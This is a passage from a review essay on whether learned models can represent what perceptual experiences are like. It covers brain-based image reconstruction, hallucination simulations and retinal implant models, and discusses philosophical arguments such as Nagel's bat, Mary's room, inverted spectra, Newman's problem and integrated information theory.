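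MIRAGE's results also partly answer the objection about generators. Its developers made the wrong option by running a random brain pattern through the same system, so raters could not pick the right one just because it looked more realistic. However, the wrong option could show a different kind of thing, so a system that recovered only the category could still do well. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding wrong options from the same category.

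The memorised picture is also only a stand-in for what the participant imagined. Suppose she memorised a photograph of a barn but now imagines it blurred and without its door. A perfect reconstruction of her mental image would score lower because the door is missing. If the mental image and the photograph are 0.3 apart on some measure of distance, and a reconstruction is 0.4 from the photograph, the reconstruction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 from what she imagined. Averaging over more trials won't remove this error if she leaves out the door every time.

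Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants could draw, describe or select what they imagined after each trial, so that their own reports would be part of the test. The dataset behind the table already includes participants' ratings of how vivid each mental image was, so researchers could check whether more vivid images gave better reconstructions without collecting new data. None of the studies in the review's performance comparison did this.

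Brain activity may also carry content that the person doesn't experience as a picture. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a decoder used activity in V1, an early visual area, to identify what people were trying to imagine. It worked as well for people with aphantasia, who report no mental pictures, as for other people. But when the decoder had to transfer between seeing and imagining, it was right 44% of the time for people with typical imagery and no better than chance for people with aphantasia. So decoding alone is not evidence of a mental picture. The transfer result gives some support to methods that learn from seeing, because transfer failed for the people who report no pictures. These methods still depend on what *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) calls a fixed mapping between brain and mind, meaning that the same activity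 goes with the same experience whether or not there is a matching stimulus.

Reconstructions of imagined pictures also need careful scoring. In 2024, Koide-Majima and colleagues reported that their reconstructions of imagined photographs were closer to the right picture than to a wrong one 76% of the time, while an earlier method was at chance. According to a reanalysis that Kamitani and Shirakawa describe, the team had selected its best examples and measured success with features that its method was built to match. The reanalysis also found that, under a fair comparison, the team's innovations gave no clear advantage. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that they co-wrote the reanalysis, which is still under review.

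Outside this cued recall, there may be no correct picture to score a reconstruction against. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of brain scans for studying images that sounds bring to mind, has no single correct picture for a given sound. Dreams also lack a cue. *Making Your Dreams A Reality* (2025) describes an attempt to turn scans of dreaming people into a coherent video story, and notes that earlier methods could only identify the categories of things in a dream. Making the story coherent leaves the generator a great deal to invent, and the dreamer can check the result only against a memory that may be fading and that watching the video could change.

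### Simulating hallucinations

Simulating an experience does not require a brain scan. In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) used an object-recognition network to make pictures that resemble different kinds of hallucination. As with metamers, they kept the network fixed and changed a picture step by step, but here they did so to make chosen units in the network more active. If the chosen unit responds to birds, a bird gradually appears in the picture.

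Three settings control the result. The first is whether the researchers use a generator, which keeps the picture looking natural. Without it, the images are swirling and unrealistic. The second is whether they choose the target unit in advance, so that a bird, for example, appears whatever the original picture shows, or strengthen whatever the picture already activates, as when someone sees a face in a cloud. The third is whether they target a late layer of the network, which responds to whole objects, or an earlier one, which responds to patterns.

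They chose the settings from published descriptions of hallucinations in three groups. People with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia often see lifelike people or animals. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and see patterns or, less often, objects. The third group had taken psychedelic drugs.

| Hallucination | Looks natural | Grows out of the scene | Content |
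|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia | Yes | No | Objects |
| Charles Bonnet syndrome, complex | Yes | No | Objects |
| Charles Bonnet syndrome, simple | Yes | No | Patterns |
| Psychedelic, complex | No | Yes | Objects |
| Psychedelic, simple | No | Yes | Patterns |

Suzuki and colleagues report that psychedelic users and patients rated the appropriate simulations as representative of their hallucinations. In an online survey, 81 people who had taken a psychedelic in the previous year each recalled one experience. In each trial, they saw six pictures, three made with settings for psychedelic hallucinations and three with settings for neurodegenerative diseases, and picked the one most like their experience, if any was. The researchers also interviewed 22 patients and showed them grids of natural-looking and unnatural-looking simulations, but three patients with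 Charles Bonnet syndrome could not see well enough to compare them.

This is a real recognition test, and there was no stimulus that the pictures could have copied. But participants only chose the closest of six pictures, which may still be a poor likeness. They could also have chosen by a broad quality, such as strange colours, which would be enough to tell the two sets apart. The pictures certainly did not match the content of the hallucinations. For the neurodegenerative simulations, the researchers picked target units at random and got a flower, a bird, a mushroom, a lamp and a volcano, while patients with these diseases typically see people and animals, so a patient could at most recognise the general character of her hallucinations.

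That character also came from the researchers, not the network. They had read that psychedelic hallucinations are unrealistic and grow out of the scene, and they set up the simulation to match. The ratings support those descriptions and show that the settings can express them, but researchers would need new descriptions to apply the model to a different group of patients.

An earlier system, the Hallucination Machine, immersed people in a simulation by showing them panoramic video in a virtual-reality headset. The video was altered with a version of Deep Dream, which strengthens whatever features a picture already activates in a neural network. *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* reports that viewers' experiences differed from those of people who watched unaltered video, and had similarities to the state that psilocybin produces. A later review,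 *Beyond the reducing valve*, notes that these images can't capture hallucinations that are indistinguishable from reality or that appear from nowhere. Suzuki and colleagues included the generator and the preselected units in their model to simulate these kinds of hallucination.

### Seeing with a retinal implant

Retinal implants stimulate surviving cells in the eyes of people who have lost their sight to retinal disease. An electrode produces a spot or streak of light called a phosphene. Users often report long streaks because the current also excites nerve fibres that pass under the electrode on their way from other parts of the retina, and the user sees light where those fibres begin. As a result, an implant with 60 electrodes often doesn't produce anything like a picture with 60 round pixels.

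The axon map model calculates this from two distances. For each cell, d is the distance from the electrode to the cell's fibre and a is the distance along the fibre back to the cell. In a simple form of the model, the brightness at the cell's position is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2ρ²) × exp(−a² / 2λ²),

where ρ sets the width of the phosphene and λ its length. Take a cell whose fibre runs directly under the electrode (d = 0) and which lies 400 micrometres away along the fibre. If λ is 100 micrometres, the brightness there is 0.03% of the maximum, and the user sees a compact spot. If λ is 400 micrometres, it is 61%, and the spot becomes a streak.

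Users who are too blind to see a simulated picture can't compare it with their artificial vision, so researchers asked them to draw their phosphenes instead. *Visual Fixation-Based Retinal Prosthetic Simulation* (2024) cites these drawings as the evidence for the model's predicted shapes. *Deep Learning–Based Scene Simplification for Bionic Vision* (2021) says that the model accurately predicted phosphene shapes from a simulated map of the nerve fibres in each patient's retina. For example, the model predicts round phosphenes near the horizontal midline, and streaks above and below it that tilt in different directions.

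The model is less well supported for whole scenes. Many simulations add the phosphenes together, and *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (2023) cites evidence that this is often roughly right. But *Deep Learning–Based Scene Simplification for Bionic Vision* notes that phosphenes often fail to combine into recognisable shapes. An orderly simulated letter may therefore be easier to recognise than what a user sees. Some simulations, including the one in *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026), also leave out how phosphenes fade or linger.

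Other researchers show the simulations to sighted people. *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025) used a version of the model with 13 settings that vary by user, such as the implant's position. Sighted participants can show how useful such vision would be if the simulation were accurate, but they have no implant vision to compare it with.

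### Likeness, prediction and mechanism

A simulation can resemble an experience without working as the brain does. Suzuki and colleagues say they did not design their settings to correspond directly to what goes wrong in each disease. The settings do resemble a theory of hallucination, because a target chosen in advance is like an expectation so strong that the signal from the eyes can't correct it.

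Conversely, a model could have the right mechanism and produce pictures that nobody would recognise. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* explores the idea that these drugs move the brain towards a dream-like state. Its networks learned to represent handwritten digits. As the researchers shifted the networks towards such a state, the digits gained extra strokes and eventually lost all connection with the input. Nobody would recognise a psychedelic experience in these distorted digits, but the theory doesn't require that, so measurements of the brain would test it better than drug users' ratings of the images.

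The axon map model comes closest to showing both what an experience looks like and what causes it, because the path of the nerve fibres explains why a streak points the way it does. However, it is a formula that people derived from the anatomy of the eye, not a learned model. The illusion decoder is learned, and it can use brain activity alone to produce a line that participants report seeing. But Cheng and colleagues note that their method mainly reveals what the brain represents and little about how the brain produces that representation.

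A prediction of what someone will see is easier to prove wrong than a picture meant to resemble what they saw. If the axon map model predicts a long streak from an electrode and the user draws a round spot, the prediction is wrong. Someone asked to pick the most psychedelic-looking of six pictures can indicate that all six look wrong only by declining to choose.

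## Could a model match every relation between experiences and still leave out what they are like?

The person with the implant can say when a simulated phosphene has the wrong shape, but philosophers have worried more about a model that nobody could fault in this way. Suppose a learned model reproduced every human similarity judgement for every pair of colours, sounds and smells, and its internal states had the same arrangement. Whether it would represent everything about what those experiences are like depends on whether there is more to them than their relations.

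### Experiences as places on a map

Structuralists about experience think that an experience's relations to other experiences fix what it is like, so a model that matched every relation would leave nothing out. *Sensory Qualities* (1993), by the philosopher Austen Clark, is an early source for this view. He started from the matching and discrimination experiments that psychologists use to build quality spaces, and proposed to define each colour quality by its place in the resulting order.

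David Rosenthal, another philosopher, defines these qualities by what a creature can tell apart. People can sometimes tell stimuli apart without being aware of them, so in Rosenthal's view a state can have a place in the quality space without being conscious, and it becomes conscious only when the person has a thought about being in it. On this view, a system could have states with the right qualities and still have no experiences.

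More recent authors add a claim about the brain. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, assumes that an experience's place in a structure fully determines which experience it is, and that the structure of brain activity mirrors this structure of experience. He starts by arguing that the senses turn light, sound waves and molecules into electrical spikes in nerve cells, so the brain receives only changes and differences, and nothing of the stimuli's own nature. This is a good reason to think that the brain's information about the world is relational, but a weaker reason to think that experience is relational, because the activity that carries the information could have a nature of its own that affects how things look.

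According to *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, a shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from every other shade. This implies holism, meaning that a change to one colour changes them all. Lyre, Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob accept holism in an earlier paper, *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. Taken strictly, holism implies that a person with red-green colour blindness would also experience blue differently, since blue's distances from red and green have changed. By the same reasoning, a model that had only the greens wrong would have no colour exactly right, though it could still be close.

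Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, sees early signs of a "structural turn", because nearly every field that studies consciousness now uses mathematical spaces to describe it. He distinguishes the claim that structure is all there is to what an experience is like from the weaker claim that structure is all we can know about it. Researchers can also use structural methods without accepting either claim, and Kob (2023) defends the methods on that basis in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*.

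If there is nothing more to experience than its structure, a model with the complete structure would leave nothing out. If structure is just all we can know about experience, the model could still leave something out, but nothing that anyone could ever check. Neither claim implies that the model has experiences. Lyre says his account concerns what a conscious experience is like, not which states are conscious.

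Lee-Youngzie and colleagues distinguish relations between experiences, such as the similarity of red to orange, from relations between the parts of a single experience. A complete model would have to match both. How light square B looks in the checker-shadow illusion depends on what surrounds it, so a table of ratings for grey patches on a plain background would not include it. A model could match that table perfectly and still lack most of the structure of an ordinary visual scene.

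### Nagel's bat and the eyeless Martian

Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper about bats is the usual starting point for the opposite view. Nagel argued that studying a bat's sonar, in however much detail, won't tell us what using it is like for the bat. He thought only a creature with a similar enough point of view could grasp such facts.

Science normally makes progress by moving away from particular points of view. Nagel imagines a Martian who can't see but understands lightning as well as we do, because lightning is more than the way it looks to people. But if the subject is how lightning looks to people, moving away from the human point of view takes us further from it. Nagel allows that people can know what each other's experiences are like, because this point of view belongs to a type of creature rather than to one individual. A learned model is more like the Martian than like another person,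 although it has learned from an enormous number of human reports.

Near the end of the paper, Nagel proposes developing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that someone who can't have them could understand. One example is explaining what seeing is like to a person blind from birth. Nagel thinks comparing red to the sound of a trumpet would be of little use to her. He finds structural features of perception more promising, although he adds that "something would be left out".

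Nagel's argument doesn't rule out a model that represents structural features of perception, such as the colour circle, the octave and the direction of an illusion. He denies only that these features are all there is to what perception is like. He doesn't say how much they leave out, and he allows that better concepts could reduce it.

In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2020) turns Nagel's remark into a definition by calling an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to find out whether two people share it. How red looks to someone may be non-collatable, but people can compare notes on whether red looks more like orange than like blue. Kleiner therefore builds his space of experience from the labels people give to aspects of their experience, not from the aspects themselves. Most of the models in the studies above learned from similar material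 or were compared with it.

One reply to Nagel is that the inside and outside points of view are views of the same thing. *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* treats what it is like to be a bat and the computations in the bat's brain as equivalent structures, one seen from inside the system and the other from outside. If this is right, a complete outside description would describe the same thing that the bat experiences. But an observer who has only that description still isn't in the bat's position, so this is more an objection to Nagel's claims about reality than to his claims about understanding.

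### What Mary could work out in her room

The philosopher Frank Jackson made a related argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. When she goes outside and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. She already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical.

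Mary's books would describe how similar different colours look to people, so before she leaves the room she knows that red looks more like orange than like blue, and by how much. A language model trained only on text might know this too.

This knowledge would be more useful to her than the story suggests. Suppose the first colours she sees are 93 unlabelled patches. She could rate their similarity and use unsupervised alignment to match her ratings to the ones in her books. If the pattern of similarities is lopsided enough, she could name nearly every patch without help. This wouldn't work with only two patches, because the distance between them is the same whichever way she names them. Daniel Dennett, who rejected Jackson's argument, imagined a similar case in which Mary's captors try to trick her with a blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she already knows in detail how blue and yellow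 would affect her.

In both cases, though, Mary has to see the colours first. She can then use her books to work out which of her new experiences people call red, but it is much harder to believe that she could have learned from them beforehand what that experience would be like.

Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact. Similarly, a person can read everything ever written about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle, and no one concludes from this that cycling involves non-physical facts. If Nemirow and Lewis are right, a model could represent every fact about what red is like and lack only these abilities. A VLM that finds the red objects in a photograph can recognise red in a limited sense. But Mary's new ability is to recognise an experience when she has it again, which a system without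 experiences can't do.

The ability reply has trouble with fine shades of colour. Someone looking at a paint chart can know exactly what shade 17 looks like, but a minute later she may be unable to tell it from shade 18 or picture it precisely. She seems to have known what it was like without gaining the abilities to recognise, remember or imagine it.

Other critics of Jackson accept that Mary gains knowledge but think she learns an old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone who knows that a glass contains water can learn that it contains H₂O, though these are the same substance. On this view, a model could represent the fact, but not in the way Mary does once she has seen red. Jackson later gave up his conclusion that some facts aren't physical. His change of mind does little to show that a model could represent what seeing red is like, because the ability reply and the old-fact reply both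 accept that Mary lacked something in the room. They disagree about whether it was knowledge of a fact.

### Swapping the colours

The inverted spectrum challenges structuralism more directly. Suppose red things look to Ann the way green things look to Bob, and green things look to her the way red things look to him. They both learned to call tomatoes red, so they never notice. If all their similarity judgements also agree, their experiences have the same structure but are different, and structuralism is false.

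In the colour square described earlier, red and green are at opposite corners, each at distance 1 from yellow and from blue. Swapping red and green leaves all six distances unchanged. If human colour experience had this shape, no similarity rating could distinguish Ann from Bob.

Structuralists reply that human colour space is lopsided. Suppose Bob rates yellow as 1 away from red but only 0.8 away from green. If a tomato looks to Ann the way grass looks to Bob, and vice versa, she will say the tomato is 0.8 away from a lemon and the grass is 1 away. Bob will say the opposite, so an experimenter could discover the swap without asking either of them to describe red.

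Real colours are asymmetrical in several ways. Paßler and Doerig note that blues can appear darker than yellows, which gives the colour space a tilted, cone-like shape. Swapping blue and yellow would therefore change the pattern of light and dark. A swap of red and green is harder to rule out this way, because strong reds and greens differ less in lightness. The successful alignment of GPT-4's colour ratings with human ones is some evidence that this swap would also change the distances between colours. If it preserved them all, the swapped match would have fit as well as the correct one.

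This reply has limits. A swap might change the distances by less than people's ratings vary from day to day, in which case no experiment of this kind would detect it. Lopsidedness also rules out only rearrangements of the same experiences. Ann's colours might all be unlike any Bob has seen and still lie at the same distances from each other. The argument could also use a creature whose colours form a perfect square, if such a creature is possible. Relations wouldn't fix what its experiences are like, and it would be strange if they fixed what ours are like merely because our colours are less symmetrical.

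A structuralist can deny that the swap is possible. If an experience's place in the structure makes it the experience it is, then two people with the same structure have the same experiences, and their experiences can't be swapped while every relation stays the same. Lyre rejects inverted spectra on structuralist grounds. This position is consistent, but the impossibility of the swap follows from structuralism, so it can't also be evidence for structuralism. It seems safer to say that two people's experiences can't be the same unless their structures match, and to leave open whether a match is enough.

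### Newman's problem: a key, a coin and a shoe

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that we learn something substantial about two things by learning that they have the same structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued, against Bertrand Russell, that sameness of structure is an almost trivial claim by itself.

In the earlier example, red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue are 2 apart, and red and blue are 2.5 apart. A key, a coin and a shoe also stand in a relation with this structure, because a relation in mathematics is just a list of which things go together, and anyone can write "key and coin 1, coin and shoe 2, key and shoe 2.5". We could write the same kind of list for three planets, or for three units in an untrained network. So if we know only that three things stand in *some* relation with this structure, we know only that there are three of them.

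In Lyre's example, we know only that ">" puts some objects in order, so the sign could mean "greater than", "older than" or "more jealous than".

Researchers who compare models with people avoid the worst of Newman's objection by choosing a specific relation between a model's internal states, such as the angle between two lists of activations, and testing whether it follows the similarities that people report. That test can fail, and often does. A match is weaker evidence if a researcher tries many layers, measures of distance and ways of weighting the units, then reports the best result. The more options they try, the closer the comparison comes to the arbitrary match with the key, the coin and the shoe.

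We also have to specify the relation on the human side. A person can do this by pointing, as in "I mean the likeness you notice between red and orange". Kleiner argues that pointing fails for non-human systems, including large language models, because they don't share our use of the words. This is a serious problem for saying which experiences a model has, but less of a problem for modeling human perception, because people can say which relation between their own experiences they mean.

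### Which relations should count?

Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude made-up relations. One is to count only natural relations, such as "heavier than". David Lewis introduced this idea, and David Chalmers favours it for experience. Kleiner raises three problems. Scientists keep revising what counts as natural. Saying which relations are natural may require more than structural language. And experiences don't come with mathematical relations attached, since nobody experiences colour as a set of points with distances between them.

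Lyre's own solution concerns how the brain can represent the world at all. He relies on relations in space and time, which the sense organs pass on directly. For example, two taps on the arm, one after the other, cause neural activity in the same order. This approach works well for where and when things happen, but it is less clear how it would account for the similarity between two hues.

Kleiner builds up his solution in three steps, and the first two fall short:

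1. Require that something in experience corresponds to each relation. This is too weak, because anything in experience would do.
2. Require that it also connects the same number of things. This is still too weak, because "looks like" and "looks lighter than" both connect two.
3. Require, as he and Ludwig had already proposed, that it persists exactly when a change of experience preserves the relation.

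If red and orange look alike to someone, they will still look alike when the colours change to crimson and scarlet, but not when the orange changes to green. "Looks like" therefore corresponds to something in experience that is present when the relation holds and absent when it doesn't. Nothing in experience corresponds to the list on the piece of paper in this way, so the list doesn't count.

Kleiner also proves that a single relation can't meet his condition if no change preserves it. Structuralists can accept this and keep their answer to the inverted spectrum, that hardly any rearrangement preserves the structure of colour, if they treat that structure as several relations. Suppose red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue are 2 apart, and red and blue are 2.5 apart. Exchanging the colours in one pair preserves that pair's relation but neither of the others, so each relation alone allows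 one exchange, but any two together rule out every exchange. Kleiner has no objection to relations that jointly rule out every exchange.

Paßler and Doerig look instead at how the rest of the system uses a structure. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam: an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't about Churchill, because his appearance had no influence on it. Patterns of brain activity could also match the colour circle by accident. Paßler and Doerig therefore require that later processes use the arrangement, and that it affects behaviour in a way that preserves the structure. They conclude that patterns of activity can meet this requirement, but that the brain's wiring can't by itself.

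They call the surrounding processes the "computational context", and argue that it also determines what a structure is about. Suppose a network has eight internal states arranged in a ring. The same ring could represent eight hues, eight compass directions or eight times of day. There is a reason to say that it represents hue if later stages use neighbouring states to judge that two surfaces have similar colours, but not if nothing uses the ring.

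Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested how much one can read from relations once somebody has specified them. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one per digit. He shuffled the units and tried to work out which was which from how similar their incoming connections were, as follows:

1. Take five networks in which the digit for each unit is known, and average their tables of similarities.
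2. Take a new network with shuffled units, and calculate its table.
3. Try all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten units, and keep the order that brings the new table closest to the average one.

Guessing would identify 10% of the units. The method identified 38% in networks with standard training and 100% in networks trained with dropout, which switches off some units at random during training. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so this difference couldn't be seen from their accuracy. In one standard network, many wrong orders fitted almost as well as the right one. The human colour table could have the same weakness, since a search for the best match doesn't show how much better that match is than the others.

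When Lässig used only two of the units, he did no better than chance, for the same reason that Mary can't name two patches. His results support the reply from lopsidedness but don't solve Newman's problem. He chose the relation himself, and he could tell which unit stood for 3 only because he had five networks with labels. Without those networks, he would have had ten units in a distinctive arrangement and no way to tell that they stood for digits.

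### Structure inside a single experience

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that an experience's quality depends on how its own parts relate to each other, not on how it compares with other experiences. On this account, visual space feels extended, for example, because of how its regions include and overlap each other. IIT identifies the structure formed by these relations with a Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi), a structure of causes and effects within the physical system that has the experience. If IIT is right, red would look the way it does even to someone who had never seen another colour.

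Supporters of IIT hold that "all quality is structure", so in principle mathematics could describe the redness of red completely. Their view therefore doesn't bring back the private, indescribable redness that structuralists reject. They agree with structuralists like Lyre that structure is enough, but disagree about where that structure is.

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, a chapter from August 2026 of which Tononi is a co-author, try to combine IIT with the relational methods of Tsuchiya and others. IIT starts from introspection, which works fairly well for space and time. It fails for colour because people can't find any parts in the experience of red, which Hendren and colleagues describe as "monolithically red". IIT's account of colour is therefore still a placeholder. They suggest filling it in from the outside:

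1. Collect similarity ratings, and build a map of the colours.
2. Find the groups of neurons that support the experience of each colour.
3. Calculate the causal structure of each group, or of a simplified model of it.
4. Check whether the similarities between these structures reproduce the ratings.
5. Look for the feature of the structures that makes them match, and treat it as a candidate for what the experience of a colour consists of.

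No one has yet done this for colour, because the calculation is very demanding and neuroscientists don't know enough about the neurons involved. Step 4 can rule out a bad candidate, but even more computing power wouldn't let it show that a good one is unique. Two faces look alike because of what each face is like, but many different sets of faces would get the same similarity ratings. Likewise, many different sets of inner structures could have the same distances between them.

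Supporters of the relational approach argue from mathematics that it may leave out less than this suggests. According to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem about abstract structures, an object's relations to all the other objects of its kind determine the object, up to differences that the structure doesn't capture. Tsuchiya and the mathematician Hayato Saigo apply this to colours. On their account, we could learn something about redness itself from the full set of relations. But the lemma compares objects while everything else is held fixed. In an inverted spectrum all the colours change together, so the lemma doesn't rule it out.

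Hendren and colleagues also claim that IIT solves Newman's problem for the relational approach, because the inner structure of each experience gives the measured relations a non-arbitrary basis. But Kleiner uses IIT as his clearest example of a theory that has the problem. He argues that IIT assigns a mathematical structure to a system but doesn't specify what the parts of that structure correspond to in experience.

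Each side seems to be partly right. IIT does specify its physical relations, since they concern causes and effects that someone could in principle measure, and a made-up list wouldn't qualify. In experience, introspection can supply the interpretation for space, where people can notice that one region contains another. It can't do this for colour, so Kleiner's objection still applies there. The proposed use of similarity ratings would help only by bringing back relations between experiences, which IIT was supposed to explain.

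### What each position lets a learned model represent

More similarity ratings won't decide between these positions, because they mostly predict the same ratings. They differ over what a learned model would represent if it had the complete structure of human experience and used it:

| Position | What the model could represent | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Relations are all there is to what an experience is like | Everything about what experiences are like | Nothing |
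| Relations are all we can know about it | Everything that anyone can know about it | Possibly something unknowable |
| Nagel | The structural features of experience | What only a creature with a similar point of view can grasp |
| Jackson's original argument | Every physical fact and every relation | The fact of what red looks like |
| The ability reply | Every fact about what red looks like | The abilities to recognise, remember and imagine the experience |
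| Inverted spectra are possible | How similar any two experiences are | Which experiences they are |
| Integrated information theory | How similar experiences are and, given a description of it, the inner structure of each | The inner structure, if the model has learned only similarities |

Newman's problem arises before we consider any of these rows. Unless someone specifies which relations between the model's states should match which relations between experiences, any model with enough states has "the complete structure". Paßler and Doerig's requirement explains why the model has to use the structure. If the model didn't use it, they would have no reason to count it as being about colour.

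None of the positions requires the model to have experiences in order to represent the relations between them. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) require a sentient machine to have signals whose similarity structure reflects the machine's own sensory states. A language model's statement that red is more like pink than like blue doesn't meet this condition, because at best it reflects knowledge of the colours and of how others perceive them. This is a reason to deny that the model is sentient, but not to deny that it represents human perception, since such a representation has to be about how others perceive things.

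## What would a study have to show?

A model can contain a human-like arrangement of colours without using it, so finding the arrangement isn't enough to show that the model represents how colours look. A study would also have to test what the arrangement does inside the model and rule out easier ways the model could produce human-like answers.

### Information that nothing uses

Imagine a tiny network that looks at the checker shadow and has two internal units. The first unit's activity equals the light that a square sends to the eye, which is 20 for both A and B. The second unit's activity equals the setting at which people say a grey patch looks like the square, which is 20 for A and 34 for B. The network calculates its answer as

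answer = (1 × first unit) + (0 × second unit).

An experimenter who records both units can decode the human match perfectly from the second one. But the network doesn't use that unit to produce its output, which is 20 for both squares and would stay 20 if someone switched the unit off.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that researchers may mean when they say that a brain or a network represents something. They may mean that a state carries information, that the information matters to the system's goals, that it is in a format later stages could use, or that later stages do use it. The signals from the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple read-out could name it. A powerful decoder might do that processing itself and find information that the system could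 not easily extract, so many researchers use only weighted sums as decoders. If a weighted sum recovers the information, a later stage could use it, but this does not show that any stage does.

Baker and colleagues allow more than one definition of representation. On the loosest, a state represents anything it depends on, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This definition doesn't easily account for mistakes. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image left to right reaches to the left for things on the right, although her visual system carries as much information about their positions as before. We can say that it misrepresents those positions only because of how she uses the information.

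A state's content can also be ambiguous. Some cells in the early visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could stand for an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. Similarly, a state that is higher for square B than for square A could stand for the paint, the shadow or how light the square looks. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs scenes in which the three vary separately, and has to test whether the model uses the state to answer questions about the paint, the shadow or the apparent lightness.

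### Does a matching structure give a state its meaning?

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams discusses an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues recorded the internal states of BERT and two other text-trained models for colour words. The arrangement of these states corresponded modestly to the colours' positions in CIELAB. Williams warns against concluding from this that the models represent colours. As Newman's objection implies, correspondences are easy to find, so this one could be a coincidence. It could also be a by-product of a correspondence with something else, such as how the words are used. "Violet" and "purple" appear in similar sentences, so a model that only tracked which words appear in similar sentences might arrange colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged.

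Philosophers who think that structure can give a state its content therefore usually require, as Paßler and Doerig do, that the system uses the correspondence. They also require that the system's success at some task depends on how good the correspondence is. One of Williams's examples is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to several models of route planning, rats use this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. If the pattern did not match which places are neighbours, the rat would choose worse routes.

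It is harder to see how a text-only model could meet this condition. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a super-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. They argue that the octopus can't know what "coconut" means because it has never come across one. Williams thinks text-only models could plausibly represent things outside language, but only if a correspondence with those things explains the models' success at some task. Since the models only receive and produce text, their tasks seem to be about text alone.

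Predicting people's colour judgements is a suitable task because success depends on how colours look to people. An experimenter could shift a model's state for turquoise towards its state for red and check whether the model's ratings get worse in the expected way. The best test colours would be ones for which word use and appearance differ. For example, "red" and "green" often occur together in texts about traffic lights and Christmas, but the colours look very different. If the model predicts people's judgements by relying on a pattern that follows appearance even where ordinary word use does not, there is little reason to deny that it represents how similar colours look to people, even if it has only found a subtler pattern in text.

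### Overall scores or controlled experiments?

Much of the evidence about vision models consists of overall scores. Researchers show many pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, then calculate how well the network's responses predict those of the person or monkey. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that a high score is poor evidence that two systems work alike. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has a completely different mechanism.

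In one experiment, researchers added a small patch of pixels to photographs, in a different position for each category of object. A network trained on these photographs learned to sort them by the patch instead of the object. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare the network with neurons in macaque IT cortex. For one network, they had placed the patches close together for categories with similar IT activity and far apart for categories with different activity. This network matched the neurons about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, so the score did not reveal that it was using the patches.

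Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by experiments that change one factor at a time. They recommend "severe" tests, which a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way. One example is putting the wrong texture on a shape. A model that fails is relying too much on texture, whereas a low overall score doesn't show researchers what to fix.

The journal published the article with replies from other researchers, including DiCarlo and colleagues, who maintain Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. They object that experiments with hand-made stimuli cover "a near-zero fraction of image space", and doubt that explaining illusions one by one will ever produce a theory of vision. They also complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, and argue that any psychological experiment can be added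 to the ranking as another test.

Golan and colleagues describe neural networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't refute the whole approach. They want to test networks with both controlled experiments, which are precise but depend on the experimenter's assumptions, and large collections of natural pictures, which are more realistic but may not distinguish between rival explanations. Hermann and colleagues blame the way networks are trained. A network can learn to sort photographs even when all the labels have been shuffled, so it can learn almost anything, and training it to name objects does little to make it learn about shape. Someone who wants to sit on a chair needs to know its shape and position, not its upholstery, so Hermann and colleagues would train networks to move around and handle things.

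Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, reply that they never proposed abandoning neural networks. They welcome controlled experiments in Brain-Score, as long as the ranking measures the effect of each change instead of averaging across conditions. They also cite a successful controlled study of how glossy surfaces look, in which networks that learned without labels made human-like misjudgements of gloss, while networks that learned from labels did not.

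Controlled experiments are especially important for studying appearance, because a network that measured only physical properties would score well on ordinary photographs. DiCarlo and colleagues are right that one kind of illusion is too narrow a test, but researchers can make controlled changes to many kinds of scene, including realistic ones.

How much a model's mechanism matters depends on the claim. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) distinguish statistical tools from computational models. Someone designing a dashboard needs only a statistical tool that predicts what drivers will see, whether or not it works like a driver's visual system. But the mechanism is essential to the claim that a model's internal states are organised the way human appearances are.

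### Can context stand in for experience?

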